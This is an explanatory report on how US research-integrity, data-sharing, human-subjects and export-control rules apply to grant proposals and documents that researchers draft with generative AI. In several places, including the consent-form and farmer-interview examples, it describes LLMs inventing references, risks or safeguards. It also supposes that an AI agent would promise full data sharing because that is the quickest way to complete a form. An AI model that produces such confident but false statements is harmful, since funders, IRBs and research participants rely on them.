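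A PI might ask a chatbot for a source on drought and soil fungi, receive a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, and paste it into the proposal. Two parts of the test for misconduct are easy to meet in this case. No field accepts citing works that don't exist, and anyone can establish that the paper doesn't exist by searching for it.

The PI's state of mind is harder to prove. HHS does not specify who has to know about the risk. Resnik and Hosseini argue that AI tools are so well known for inventing references that a researcher who doesn't check the output is reckless. An NIH applicant would struggle to claim not to have known about the risk, because NIH warned of fabricated citations in its 2025 notice. Still, a PI who looked up 58 of 60 references has a good case for honest error, unlike one who looked up none.

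Several people usually contribute to a proposal, so a committee also has to decide who was reckless. Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, discuss the 2018 case *ORI v. Kreipke*, which shows that under the older rule a PI could be liable for recklessly letting false material into a proposal. That a postdoc added the material is therefore not a complete defence. The law firm Choate (2026) observes that many misconduct claims concern errors by junior researchers that a diligent supervisor might have caught.

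Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, argues that intent is hard to establish afterward and that institutions should set standards for AI use beforehand. A committee could then ask whether the PI had done the checks the university requires instead of guessing their intent. ORI does not require universities to have an AI policy, but it says one may help committees decide cases.

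The remaining part of the test is whether the invented reference counts as fabrication. Fabrication concerns data or results, and a citation in a background paragraph doesn't seem to be either.

### When a reference is data

In March 2026, David Resnik of NIH and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argued that some invented references count as fabrication. They had previously thought that none did.

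Their case depends on what counts as data, which the federal misconduct rules leave undefined. They borrow a definition from the White House budget office, under which research data are the factual records that scientists accept as necessary to validate findings. Most references don't qualify, because they give credit, supply background or justify a method. But references do qualify when they are the evidence for a study's findings, as in a review article that draws its conclusions from the papers it has collected, or a bibliometric study that looks for patterns in the literature itself, such as growth in the number of authors per paper.

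For example, a review of a drug's side effects might report that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction. If an AI tool made up those five articles, the finding has no evidence behind it. A researcher who never checked the tool's output would have fabricated data recklessly.

Resnik and Hosseini rule out plagiarism because an invented reference takes nothing from anyone, and falsification because the tool made the reference up instead of altering a real one. They regard wrong dates and misread sources as poor scholarship but not misconduct.

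They anticipate the objection that their reading stretches the definition beyond what its drafters intended. They concede that the drafters probably weren't thinking of AI, but say they are applying the rule's existing reasoning to a new situation. For systematic reviews this is convincing, since a person who invented five studies without any software would clearly have fabricated evidence. They also quote an EU definition of research data that excludes scientific publications, which is slightly awkward for their argument. A US committee has no duty to follow EU law, but a defence lawyer might well bring up the definition.

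The other objection is that universities would be overwhelmed by allegations. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they aren't asking anyone to audit the existing literature, and that only references serving as data would count. Without that restriction, one bad citation in a background paragraph could lead to a misconduct proceeding. HHS's estimates of the recordkeeping and reporting time for each step of a proceeding add up to about 960 hours for a case that goes through every step, including 300 for recording and transcribing interviews. That is half a person's working year, which would be excessive for an error a librarian could find in a few minutes.

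Few proposals use references as data, but those with a pilot literature search do. For example, a PI might report finding 14 trials of a treatment, none of them in children. If three of the 14 don't exist, the pilot result is false. Citing a non-existent paper by the team is also serious if the proposal attributes a finding to it, such as "we showed that the dry plots lost a third of their species". The finding is then made up, whatever a committee decides about the reference.

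### What NIH and ORI have told researchers

On May 14, 2026, NIH and ORI staff published joint reminders on AI, in which NIH listed situations that the two bodies may consider possible misconduct. They include generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, altering images without full disclosure, and copying substantial portions of text with AI tools. Another is presenting non-existent, AI-generated references "overtly as real", which "could constitute data fabrication". The staff linked this last example to a 2026 paper, presumably Resnik and Hosseini's, but left out its central condition that the references must serve as data. A PI who saw only the reminders would conclude that any invented reference might be fabrication. "Overtly" may mean that the applicant must know the reference is false, but the staff did not explain the term.

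Three months later, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) took the narrower view in its *Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published on August 14 according to ORI's guidance list. University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarizes the guidance for its researchers. In ORI's view, an invented reference in a proposal or paper may not meet the definition of fabricated data. Where references are themselves data, as in a literature review, an invented reference can be the subject of a misconduct allegation. In any document, it may break a funder's or journal's policies. Ankura describes ORI's position in the same way.

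The August guidance should carry more weight because it is later and because ORI, which makes the federal findings, wrote it for the committees that decide cases. A PI accused over a background reference therefore has a fairly good defence, though not a certain one, because ORI wrote "may not" and the guidance only interprets the 2024 rule. "Literature review" is also ambiguous, since many researchers use the term for the background section of a proposal. ORI's reason, that the references are data, suggests that it means research whose subject is the literature.

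A committee that followed the guidance would probably treat common cases as follows.

| What the PI did | Likely result under the HHS rule |
|---|---|
| Pasted an invented reference into a background paragraph | Probably not fabrication, though NIH's reminders leave it open |
| Counted invented studies in a pilot literature review | Fabrication, if the PI was at least reckless |
| Presented AI-generated measurements as laboratory results | Fabrication, and hard to explain as an error |
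| Submitted chatbot text that closely copies a published article | Plagiarism, if the PI was at least reckless |
| Had AI write the specific aims, which are accurate and copied from nobody | Not misconduct, although NIH won't consider the application |

In the reminders, NIH also mentioned applications that are completely AI-generated and "may have incorrect, misleading, or copied information". Under the HHS definition, only the incorrect or copied information could be misconduct, not the use of AI to write the application.

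### Detectors, disclosure and chat logs

ORI says that a committee needs proof beyond an AI detector's result. According to Ankura, a detector may supply leads, but ORI sets no threshold of reliability, and it suggests that committees may need an AI specialist when a case involves a detector. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect one would show only that AI wrote the words. A committee would still need evidence of a fabricated result or a copied passage. If NIH detects AI text in a funded proposal and refers the case to ORI, the detector's score may start an investigation but can't decide it.

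According to Ankura, ORI cautions that plagiarism software may have limited ability to find plagiarized material in AI-generated proposals. An LLM can restate another scientist's idea in new words, which leaves no matching text to find. ORI expects researchers to determine whether the text or ideas they take from AI came from another person's work, and to cite the original. This is feasible for a paragraph but much harder for an idea, because the PI would have to know the literature well enough to recognize it.

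ORI recommends that researchers disclose which generative AI tools they used in research or in preparing a grant proposal, and how they used them. Disclosure can help a researcher answer an allegation, but the University of Arizona stresses that it is "not a safe harbor", since a disclosed use can still depart from accepted practice. ORI is stricter about data than about prose. If researchers use AI to generate or process data and then hide or misdescribe this, a committee may treat it as evidence of fabrication or falsification. Researchers may not realize that their data has been altered, because some smartphone cameras alter images automatically. If a generative AI tool has changed research data, the researcher has to prove that it was an honest error.

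ORI asks for more disclosure than Resnik and Hosseini did in a separate paper, whose scheme the University of Arizona reproduces. Resnik and Hosseini would make disclosure mandatory for drafting and for translating whole papers, optional for correcting grammar, and unnecessary when AI only suggests clearer words. They would also make it optional for finding references, which is a little surprising because that use is the most likely to produce invented references.

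Under the HHS rule, knowingly destroying research records after learning of an allegation is also evidence of misconduct, as is claiming to have records but refusing to hand them over. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs. According to Ankura, ORI doesn't specify which AI material to keep, and the logs may be on a personal laptop or a company's servers. A log can help or harm the PI. For example, it may show that the PI asked the chatbot whether its references were real and accepted its answer that they were. That would show some concern about the risk, but also reliance on a very poor check, which misses most faulty references if the chatbot doesn't search.

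### NSF's definition

NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) keeps the three kinds of misconduct and adds that they count even if the researcher relied on another person, an organization or a tool to commit them. It expressly includes AI tools. The change applies to awards made on or after December 8, 2025.

A PI who submits AI-generated measurements as real ones has fabricated data, just as if a hired writer had made them up, and blaming the chatbot is no excuse. NSF did not make AI use itself misconduct. Its definition also leaves open whether invented references count as data, a question that ORI has partly answered.

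Universities can read too much into the change. The University of Arizona warns that a project may be flagged for research misconduct under the December notice if the PI doesn't explain AI use in the project description. The notice doesn't make failure to disclose AI use misconduct, and NSF's policy only encourages disclosure. The warning may do little harm as advice, but a committee that applied it literally would punish a PI for omitting a disclosure that NSF has left voluntary.

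### Allegations and findings

The 2025 totals come from the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2024 totals come from the office's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and a summary by the lawyers Martin and Merrill (2026).

| ORI, calendar year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Cases closed | 119 | 177 |
| Closed with an ORI finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |
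| ORI declined to pursue after an investigation | 43 | 82 |
| Closed with no finding of misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| Closed before an investigation | 39 | 50 |

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) does not appear to have published any finding based on the use of generative AI in a proposal. Its 2025 report mentions AI only as a subject for the research grants it awards, and it doesn't count AI-related allegations separately. Martin and Merrill report that five of the six findings in 2024 were for falsification and fabrication. In early 2026, ORI found that a former researcher at the University of Oklahoma's medical campus had committed misconduct in research included in two grant applications, according to *ORI Updates*. ORI did not mention AI in the announcement.

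The absence of findings is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it may seem. ORI opens a case only when a university sends it a completed investigation report, and the preliminary inquiry alone may take 90 days. Few cases about proposals from late 2025, when NIH's policy took effect, could have completed that process. ORI also made only two findings of any kind in 2025, the fewest since at least 2006, compared with about ten in a typical year, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025) describes turbulence at the office after that year's government-wide job cuts.

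Universities find misconduct far more often than ORI does. ORI declined to pursue 82 cases in 2025. In each, the university had found misconduct, but ORI decided that a separate federal finding wasn't warranted or that the university's penalties were enough. Together with ORI's two findings, these account for 84 of the 127 cases closed after an investigation. A university could therefore have punished someone over AI-generated material without the case appearing among ORI's findings.

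NIH staff wrote in May that they had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools affecting the integrity of research, but described no cases. NIH has not publicly accused anyone of misconduct for submitting more than 40 applications in a single round. The three known allegations at NSF concerned reviewers, not applicants, and the inspector general closed them without a finding.

Misconduct findings in other countries are poor guides to what ORI might do, because the rules differ. China's science ministry tells researchers not to generate application materials directly with AI, so a Chinese institution could object to the use of AI without showing that anything in the application was false. UKRI forbids generating a whole section without human involvement. Under the US definition, neither practice would be misconduct unless the text also contained fabricated, falsified or plagiarized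 material.

### Penalties that need no finding

After a misconduct finding, HHS can bar researchers from federal funding across the government (debarment) or require a supervision plan for their HHS-funded research. But most consequences of using AI in a proposal don't depend on a finding. A funder can reject the proposal, and a university can discipline its own staff. After an award, NIH can also impose the penalties in its 2025 notice, which range from disallowing costs (refusing to pay for spending the grant would normally cover) to terminating the grant.

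*AI in research* (2026), an article from the publisher Frontiers, urges the research community to stop treating every AI-related problem as misconduct. A good argument for this is that a committee that can bring only the most serious charge may overreact or do nothing. Resnik and Hosseini also want universities to match the penalty to the nature and frequency of the offence.

Researchers may have less opportunity to answer an accusation that carries one of the lesser penalties, though. In a misconduct proceeding under the HHS rule, the university has to prove its case, show the researcher the draft report and allow 30 days for comments. The researcher can contest an ORI finding before an administrative law judge. NIH has described no comparable procedure for PIs whose applications it refuses because it believes AI wrote them.

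### When the False Claims Act could apply

To win a case under the False Claims Act, the government generally has to show that a claim for payment was false or rested on a false statement, that the defendant knew this, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. "Knew" includes reckless disregard for the truth and does not require an intent to defraud. A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, so a lab member who watched a PI paste in invented data has a financial reason to come forward.

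Duke University agreed in 2019 to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations under the Act that it had submitted falsified research data in grant applications and reports, according to the US Justice Department. The case did not involve generative AI, but it shows that a university, as the recipient of the grant money, can have to pay for what one employee did.

A rejected proposal creates little legal exposure because the government has paid nothing. If a proposal containing a false statement is funded, each later request for payment could count as a false claim. Liability would then depend on whether the statement was material to the funding decision. One invented reference among 60 is unlikely to have changed that decision, but invented preliminary results very probably would have, since reviewers rely on them to judge whether a project is feasible.

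An accurate application that AI wrote is the most uncertain case. It contains no fabricated data, but NIH says it won't consider such applications, which would help a plaintiff argue that AI authorship was material. The plaintiff would also need a false statement. NIH says only that "our understanding" is that an application is the original idea of the institution and its research team, which is a weaker basis for a claim than a statement the applicant signed. The argument would be much stronger if a funder asked directly whether AI had substantially developed the proposal and the PI falsely answered no. No court appears to have ruled on either situation yet.

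## Data management plans and human subjects documents

Much of a data management plan or a human subjects document consists of promises, such as "The team will deposit its data when it publishes." Nobody can check these the way a librarian checks a reference, because they are neither true nor false on the day a PI submits them. The important question is whether the team intends to keep them and is able to.

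One view is that data management plans suit AI well because they are routine text, with thousands of them covering the same points under headings that the funder sets. A researcher who has never chosen a data repository may get a better plan from an LLM than from an evening of searching. Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* that researchers at small institutions often have no data librarian to ask.

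The opposite view is that a clumsily written plan the team will follow is better than a fluent one nobody has thought about. Writing the plan makes the PI work out where the data will go and who will look after it, but a PI who starts from a finished draft can skip those questions.

### What NIH and NSF require

NSF has required a data management plan since January 2011. NIH began requiring one in 2003 for projects that requested at least $500,000 a year in direct costs, and in January 2023 it extended the requirement to any project that will generate scientific data. Until 2026, applicants to both agencies wrote their plans in prose. NSF allowed two pages, uploaded as a PDF, and NIH prescribed six headings.

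Both agencies replaced these formats in spring 2026. NSF announced its change in January. *New NSF Templates* (2026), from DMP Tool, a free service that helps researchers write data plans, describes the new online form. The applicant adds up to four broad categories of data, such as human MRI data, and completes the same fields for each. Some fields offer a list of standard answers. In May, most applicants had to type their own answers in the others, including the repository field, because few NSF directorates had supplied lists.

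NIH (2026) reduced its data management plan to seven items, most of which applicants answer with yes or no. It still accepts the plan as a document, not an online form.

| | NSF, from April 27, 2026 | NIH, from May 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What applicants commit to | For each category, the data's format, repository, release date and period of availability | Sharing as much as appropriate, on time, for as long as the repository or journal requires |
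| Free text | Titles and descriptions in each field | Up to 300 words on limits to sharing, and a 100-word table of data types and repositories |
| Limits on sharing | Applicants select and justify them | Applicants explain every "no" |
| Person responsible | A named senior team member for each category | Not included |

NIH's reason for changing its data management and sharing plan format weakens the case for AI drafting, because many applicants were already writing more than NIH wanted. NIH staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most of them acceptable, either immediately or after minor revisions, but many were too long and contained irrelevant detail. According to NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026), the underlying policy has not changed, and the agency will review the new format over the following year.

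The simpler format makes AI drafting easier, as Zeinali and colleagues expect, but it also removes most of the reason to use AI, because ticking "yes" doesn't require an LLM. The remaining work is deciding which answer is right. An NIH applicant who answers "yes" to the first three items has little left to write beyond the short table of data types and repositories, while one who answers "no" also has to explain why. Promising full sharing is therefore the quickest way to complete the form, and an AI agent that a PI has told to complete it would probably do the same.

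In DMP Tool's *What is the Future of Data Management Plans?*, Grady and Praetzellis welcome the clearer expectation that researchers share data, but worry that short answers will replace planning and that applicants may put off decisions about formats and documentation until it is too late to make them well. They would keep a short plan for the proposal and require a fuller one after the award, as Horizon Europe does. This seems sensible, because the team would write the detailed plan once it has the money, and data librarians wouldn't spend time on proposals that fail.

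### How a plan binds the award

Once NIH approves a plan, it becomes a term and condition of the award, according to Emory University's *NIH DMS Plans*. The PI reports on it every year. According to SIUE (2024), a team that has not generated or shared data as planned must explain why and what it will do about it, and a team that expects significant changes must submit a revised plan for approval. If a team does not comply with its plan, NIH may add special conditions to the award or terminate it, and may consider the noncompliance in future funding decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *What happens if I do not comply with the NIH policy*.

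NSF's new plan also becomes a term of the award, according to Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026). NSF requires recipients to share all the data behind a publication when it comes out, and to justify any exception in the plan submitted with the proposal. The program officer must approve in writing any later change to the plan that alters the project's objectives or scope. A PI who ticks "not applicable" under limits on sharing, and later realizes that some interviews would identify participants, is worse off than one who considered this at the start.

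Failing to follow a plan is usually not fraud, since plans change for good reasons. But US law can treat a promise as a false statement if the person who made it never meant to keep it. This rule is hard to apply to a PI who submits an AI-drafted plan without reading it, because that PI did not intend either to follow the plan or to break it.

### LLMs as authors of data plans

Zeinali and colleagues tested how well LLMs write data management plans in NIH's 2023 format. They started from 26 sample plans that NIH had published from real proposals, and broke the format down into 29 pieces of information. They judged that an LLM could infer all of these except the types of data, the number and kind of subjects, and the type of consent. They took these three facts from the human-written plans, because the full proposals weren't available, and put them into a prompt with the name of the NIH institute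 and the blank template.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.3 to write each plan ten times. It then chose ten of the 26 projects and recruited 21 reviewers, most of them data librarians or similar staff. Each reviewer read three plans for different projects, one by each model and one by a person, without knowing which was which.

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | Written by people |
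|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers satisfied or very satisfied | 19 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Errors flagged per plan | 2.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Reviewers who thought a person had written it | 18 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

GPT-4.1 did best in every section of the plan. Its lead over the human-written plans is too large to be due to chance, even with so few reviewers, and newer models would presumably do at least as well. Most errors in all three groups were vague language or missing content. An automatic comparison with NIH's samples had scored the two models almost equally (0.64 against 0.61 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is the maximum), so universities should not rely on such scores to evaluate drafting tools.

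The reviewers could judge whether a plan was clear, complete and in line with good practice, but not whether it was true, because they had neither the proposal nor any contact with a laboratory. A plan that nobody intended to follow would have scored just as well. The assumption that an LLM can infer 26 of the 29 items is also somewhat doubtful. An LLM can guess which repository a typical team would use and who would typically oversee the data, but a real team has to decide these things for its own project. Zeinali and colleagues recognize this and say researchers have to understand the plan and accept it as one they can commit to, but their study did not test whether researchers would.

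The team also has an interest in the result. Some of its members work at the California Digital Library, which is building a drafting tool, DMP Chef, with the institute that led the study, according to the library's *Exploring How AI Can Help Research Data Management*. The tool turns a short description of a study into a draft for the researcher to refine.

An alternative is to give the LLM more facts about the project. *Data management plan completion and reviewing through human-in-the-loop AI* (Vandenberk, 2025), a Belgian master's thesis, describes a tool that suggests answers using passages retrieved from documents the researcher uploads, such as the proposal or an earlier plan. The researcher can flag a question for the university's data staff. Eleven researchers tried the tool with two small models that ran on local computers. One model gave correct assessments 83% of the time and the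 other 40%, so the choice of model matters a lot, although a study this small can't give precise rates.

NIH applicants must also consider the agency's 2025 rule against sections substantially developed by AI. A plan written as in this experiment would seem to break the rule, but NIH would probably tolerate it. The reason for the rule is originality, which hardly applies to a data plan, and NIH allows the use of AI to reduce administrative burden. However, it has not specifically exempted AI-drafted plans.

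### Example: a repository that does not accept the data

Suppose a PI proposes to study how drought affects soil fungi and asks an LLM to fill in the repository field of the NSF form. The LLM suggests, "Raw DNA reads and soil moisture records will be archived in GenBank at the time of publication."

In this sentence, the PI has promised something the team can't do. GenBank takes assembled sequences, while raw reads belong in a sister database, the Sequence Read Archive. Neither is the place for a table of soil moisture readings. The sentence still looks right because GenBank is the best-known public database of DNA sequences and biologists often name it in their plans.

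NSF's form would not catch the mistake if the PI typed the repository's name, because the form has no information on what each repository accepts. The research office would see a completed field with a familiar name. A reviewer who sequences fungi might notice, and NSF counts the plan as part of the scientific review, but few reviewers will lower a score over it. A data librarian would quickly spot the problem, but the PI fills in the plan on NSF's site, where a librarian is less likely to see it unless the PI first prepares a copy elsewhere. DMP Tool has reproduced NSF's questions in its own templates for this reason. If no one catches the mistake earlier, GenBank's staff may be the first to notice it, two or three years into the project.

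That mistake is fairly easy to fix, because the team can choose other repositories. It would be harder to fix if the LLM had written that the university's own repository would keep 40 terabytes of microscope images for ten years. NSF's *Data Management and Sharing Plan*, a guide to the form, allows applicants to name an institutional repository. The library could then be responsible for storage that nobody had asked it about and that the budget doesn't cover.

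A careful PI could ask an LLM with web search to look up GenBank's rules, but the LLM can't find out whether the library has agreed to store the images unless someone has written that down.

### Plans that people wrote and did not follow

Many researchers have broken data-sharing promises they made without AI, so a human-written plan is not necessarily sincere. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* cites a review of 105 studies of medical research, which found that 8% of papers from 2016 to 2021 declared that their data was public, but only 2% had data that was. According to *Supporting researcher compliance*, up to 93% of researchers failed to comply with their own data-sharing statements before NIH's 2023 policy. These figures concern statements in published papers, which are easier to make carelessly than a plan that becomes a condition of an award.

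This weakens the argument that AI drafting will make plans less sincere, since many were already not very sincere. Nobody seems to have compared how often teams follow AI-drafted plans with how often they follow plans they wrote themselves. That comparison would be more informative about the risk than another test of writing quality, and NIH could make it from its annual reports if applicants disclosed how they prepared their plans.

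AI may be more useful for reviewing data management plans than for writing them. The Association of Research Libraries' *Generative AI to review DMPs and Facilitate Support Engagement* (2025) describes a prototype that Arizona State University built to compare a draft plan with a standard scoring guide and give the researcher immediate feedback. The tool was also meant to alert the relevant support staff when a plan contained certain keywords. Such an alert could, for example, tell the library about a 40-terabyte dataset. The case study reports no accuracy figures, and the team concluded that it had spent too much effort on the software and too little on telling researchers about it.

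*DMP Evaluation Criteria* (2026) describes DMP-EVA, a checker published by German research institutions that applies different criteria at the start, middle and end of a project. It is meant to judge whether a plan contains enough information for the project's current stage. This suits data plans because an honest early plan has gaps. An LLM tends to fill them, so a PI may do better to leave a field incomplete or name a provisional choice. NIH's new table allows provisional choices, since applicants may list an "example" of a repository.

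### The protocol, the consent form and what an IRB checks

A project that involves people needs three further documents, which the PI may write months apart.

- The human subjects section goes to the funder with the proposal. In an NIH application, it describes the participants, the risks to them, the protections against those risks and the likely benefits.
- The protocol goes to the IRB. It sets out in detail how the team will recruit people, what will happen to them and how it will handle their data.
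- The consent form goes to the participants, who use it to decide whether to take part.

The IRB applies the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations. Before approving a study, it must find that the team has minimized the risks, that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the team will select participants fairly, obtain proper consent and protect people's privacy. The consent form must cover, among other things, the study's purpose and procedures, foreseeable risks, how far the team will keep records confidential, whom to contact, and the right to withdraw. If the study collects identifiable information, the form must also state whether the team might remove the identifying details and use the data in future research.

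A single IRB member can approve many low-risk studies without full committee review, and IRB staff often decide whether a project needs review at all. For example, the University of California, Davis, determined that the anonymous survey of data plan reviewers by Zeinali and colleagues was not human subjects research. Only one person may therefore have a chance to catch a false statement in a low-risk application.

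### AI-drafted consent forms

Consent forms are a good use for AI because people write them badly. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, a study of AI-written forms for clinical trials, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) observe that legal jargon and length often keep participants from understanding consent forms. Villafranca, Kereliuk and colleagues (2017), in *The Appropriateness of Language Found in Research Consent Form Templates*, give the recommended reading level as below eighth grade (about age 13).

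LLMs can bring forms much closer to that level. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of 15 academic medical centres' surgical forms from grade 13.9 (university level) to grade 8.9. Five new forms that AI drafted and professionals checked averaged grade 6.7. But none of the studies in the review showed that patients understood the simpler forms better.

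Simpler wording can also lose information. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, researchers had ChatGPT-4o simplify liver surgery forms from seven South Korean institutions. One readability score improved by about a quarter, but seven liver surgery specialists rated the descriptions of risk and the overall impression lower than in the originals, according to the review of surgical studies. For example, if an LLM changed "bile leakage requiring drainage or reoperation" to "some fluid may leak," the sentence would be easier to read but would no longer mention a possible second operation.

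The clearest evidence on invented content comes from *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, a study at Beijing Tongren Hospital. Researchers had DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese LLM, write consent information from the anonymized records of 70 patients who had received targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases, and compared it with what the physicians had written. Three rheumatologists who did not know who had written each text scored the AI versions higher (a median of 60 points against 50). But when the researchers traced the statements back to their sources, they found invented information in 27.1% of the AI texts and in none of the physicians'. The AI texts were also slightly harder to read.

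Specialists rated the AI texts higher even though more than a quarter contained something false, which was established only by tracing sources. This is the danger that critics of AI-drafted promises describe. The study concerned consent to treatment, not research. The finding may be somewhat less alarming for research consent, because an IRB reads the form before anyone signs it. But an IRB compares the form with the protocol, and if an LLM drafted both, the same false statement may appear in both.

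The evidence on protocols is much thinner. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, an article about applications to IRBs and to the committees that oversee biosafety and animal research, describes one commercial tool, IRB Draft Generator. The user enters a short description, a hypothesis, the inclusion criteria and the study design, and the tool reportedly searches the medical literature and drafts a protocol. Nobody has independently validated the developers' claims. The article also cites a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 AI applications for IRB work. Only four had been trained specifically for that work, and only five could describe what an IRB does, which research it reviews and what consent normally requires. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since many such tools came out, so a current chatbot may well be the better choice.

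### Examples: interviews with farmers

Suppose a PI plans to interview 40 farmers about drought, debt and stress, and has AI draft each document separately from a one-paragraph description.

An LLM drafting the human subjects section might write, "The team will destroy all recordings and transcripts at the end of the project." This is a common safeguard that reassures reviewers, but if the PI has promised in the data management plan to put the transcripts in a public repository, one of the two statements is false. A funder's reviewer or someone in the research office might notice if they read both documents closely. The IRB probably wouldn't, because the revised Common Rule no longer requires it to compare the grant application with the protocol.

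In the protocol, the LLM writes, "Any participant who becomes distressed will speak to the project's counsellor within 24 hours." The project has no counsellor. IRB members like to see this kind of protection, so the sentence makes approval more likely. A careful member would ask for the counsellor's name. If nobody does, the gap may go unnoticed until a farmer breaks down in an interview and the student conducting it has no one to call. Departing from an approved protocol is also a breach, which the university must report to the federal government if it is serious or repeated.

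In the consent form, the LLM writes "Only members of the research team will have access to your recording." But the team uses a commercial AI service to transcribe the interviews, so a company receives every recording. The LLM left the service out because the PI's description didn't mention it, and probably produced the sentence because so many existing forms contain something like it. The IRB can catch the error only if the protocol mentions the service, and participants have no way to find out. The student who uploads the recordings is the person most likely to notice, if that student has read the consent form. Whether the team may use such a service is partly a question of confidentiality, but even a permitted service belongs in the form. An accurate sentence could read "A company's software will turn your recording into text," followed by what the company may do with the recording afterwards.

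The same sentence would also hinder data sharing. Duke University Libraries advises researchers to make sure their consent forms explicitly allow sharing, and the IRB of Duke's health system provides sample wording. A team that leaves this out may have to find its participants again, or withhold data it promised to the funder. Organizations that hold old trial data also face this problem. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) presents an LLM tool that reads past consent forms and helps establish which reuse they permit. Most of the team work at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

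### AI in IRB screening

IRB staff usually check an application for missing or inconsistent information before a member reads it, and AI could help with this. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and consent forms. They measured consistency as well as accuracy, since identical applications should get the same result. They excluded drafting from the tool's purpose, which avoids having one system both write and check the documents.

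Extraction software could put the promise in the farmers' documents to destroy transcripts next to the promise to share them. It could also list every safeguard that requires a person, such as the counsellor, so that staff could ask who that person is. It couldn't detect the transcription service, because none of the documents mentions it.

AI may also take part in the consent conversation. *RESPECT* describes a chatbot for research consent and suggests that such systems could help people who hold back with a researcher out of deference. This is plausible, and a chatbot may explain a study better than a hurried research assistant. But an IRB approves a fixed form, and a chatbot writes new sentences for each participant, so the IRB would have to approve the chatbot's likely behaviour without seeing what it will tell people.

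### Guidance for researchers and IRBs

The last major revision of the Common Rule was in 2017, before generative AI was in wide use. The rule specifies what a consent form must contain but not who or what may draft it, so a PI may have an LLM write the form, and the IRB judges the result by the usual criteria. In January 2026, *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* was still calling for specific guidance on both applicants' and reviewers' use of AI.

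General research rules fill part of the gap. ORI advises teams to disclose which AI tools they used in their research, which would cover the farmers' transcription service. NIH's new data plan includes a yes/no item on whether the team will protect participants' privacy, rights and confidentiality when it shares their data. But ORI's advice is about informing funders, institutions and readers, and the NIH item is about informing NIH, so neither requires the team to mention the AI service in the form that the farmer signs.

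An IRB could close that gap without waiting for federal guidance by asking on its application which AI tools will process participants' data and which companies will receive it. The PI would have to answer from knowledge of the project, and the IRB could compare the answer with the consent form.

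## Export controls and confidential information

To protect participants' privacy, an IRB asks which companies will receive their data. For some technical information, who receives it can determine whether the university has broken federal law. Sharing such information with a foreign person may require a government licence, even if that person works in a US laboratory.

A researcher may disclose controlled or confidential material by entering it into an AI service. A university may also get the wrong answer if it relies on an AI system to decide what the law controls.

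### Two export regimes and a category of government information

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence items and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, software and technology. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* explains that these include "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. BIS does not regulate anything that the State Department controls exclusively, so a university first has to establish which regime applies.

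Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a different category. It is unclassified information that a law or government-wide policy requires the government, or a university holding it for the government, to protect. TrustedSec's *CUI and Export Controls* (2026) explains that not all CUI has to stay with US persons and not all export-controlled information is CUI, though people often assume otherwise. A company's own design file can fall under the EAR even if the government has never seen it.

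| | ITAR | EAR | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Defence items and their technical data | Most other items, including dual-use ones | Unclassified information that the government requires holders to protect |
| Who is in charge | State Department | Commerce Department | National Archives, and the agency that supplied the information |
| Main question about an AI service | Could a foreign person get the data? | Did the data leave the country or reach a foreign person? | Is the system secure enough? |

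Sharing information within the United States can count as an export. Under ITAR, disclosing technical data to a foreign national is an export, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export". It counts as an export to that person's country, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a PI may explain a controlled manufacturing process to an Iranian-born colleague with a green card, but may need a licence to explain it to a German postdoc on a work visa.

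Stony Brook notes that most university research involves no deemed exports, because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded from the rules. The main exclusion is for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university loses the exclusion if it accepts certain restrictions, such as a sponsor's right to veto publication. The University of Utah may decline or end an agreement if it considers a sponsor's limits on publication or foreign nationals' access unreasonable.

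The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of the research but not necessarily the materials used to produce them. If a company lends a laboratory a thermal camera along with controlled design documents, the documents remain controlled even if the team publishes every measurement. A PI who knows only that the laboratory does fundamental research could easily paste those documents into a chatbot.

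### When a prompt becomes an export

A chatbot sends the user's text to its provider's server. Whether this counts as an export depends mainly on where the server is and who can read the text.

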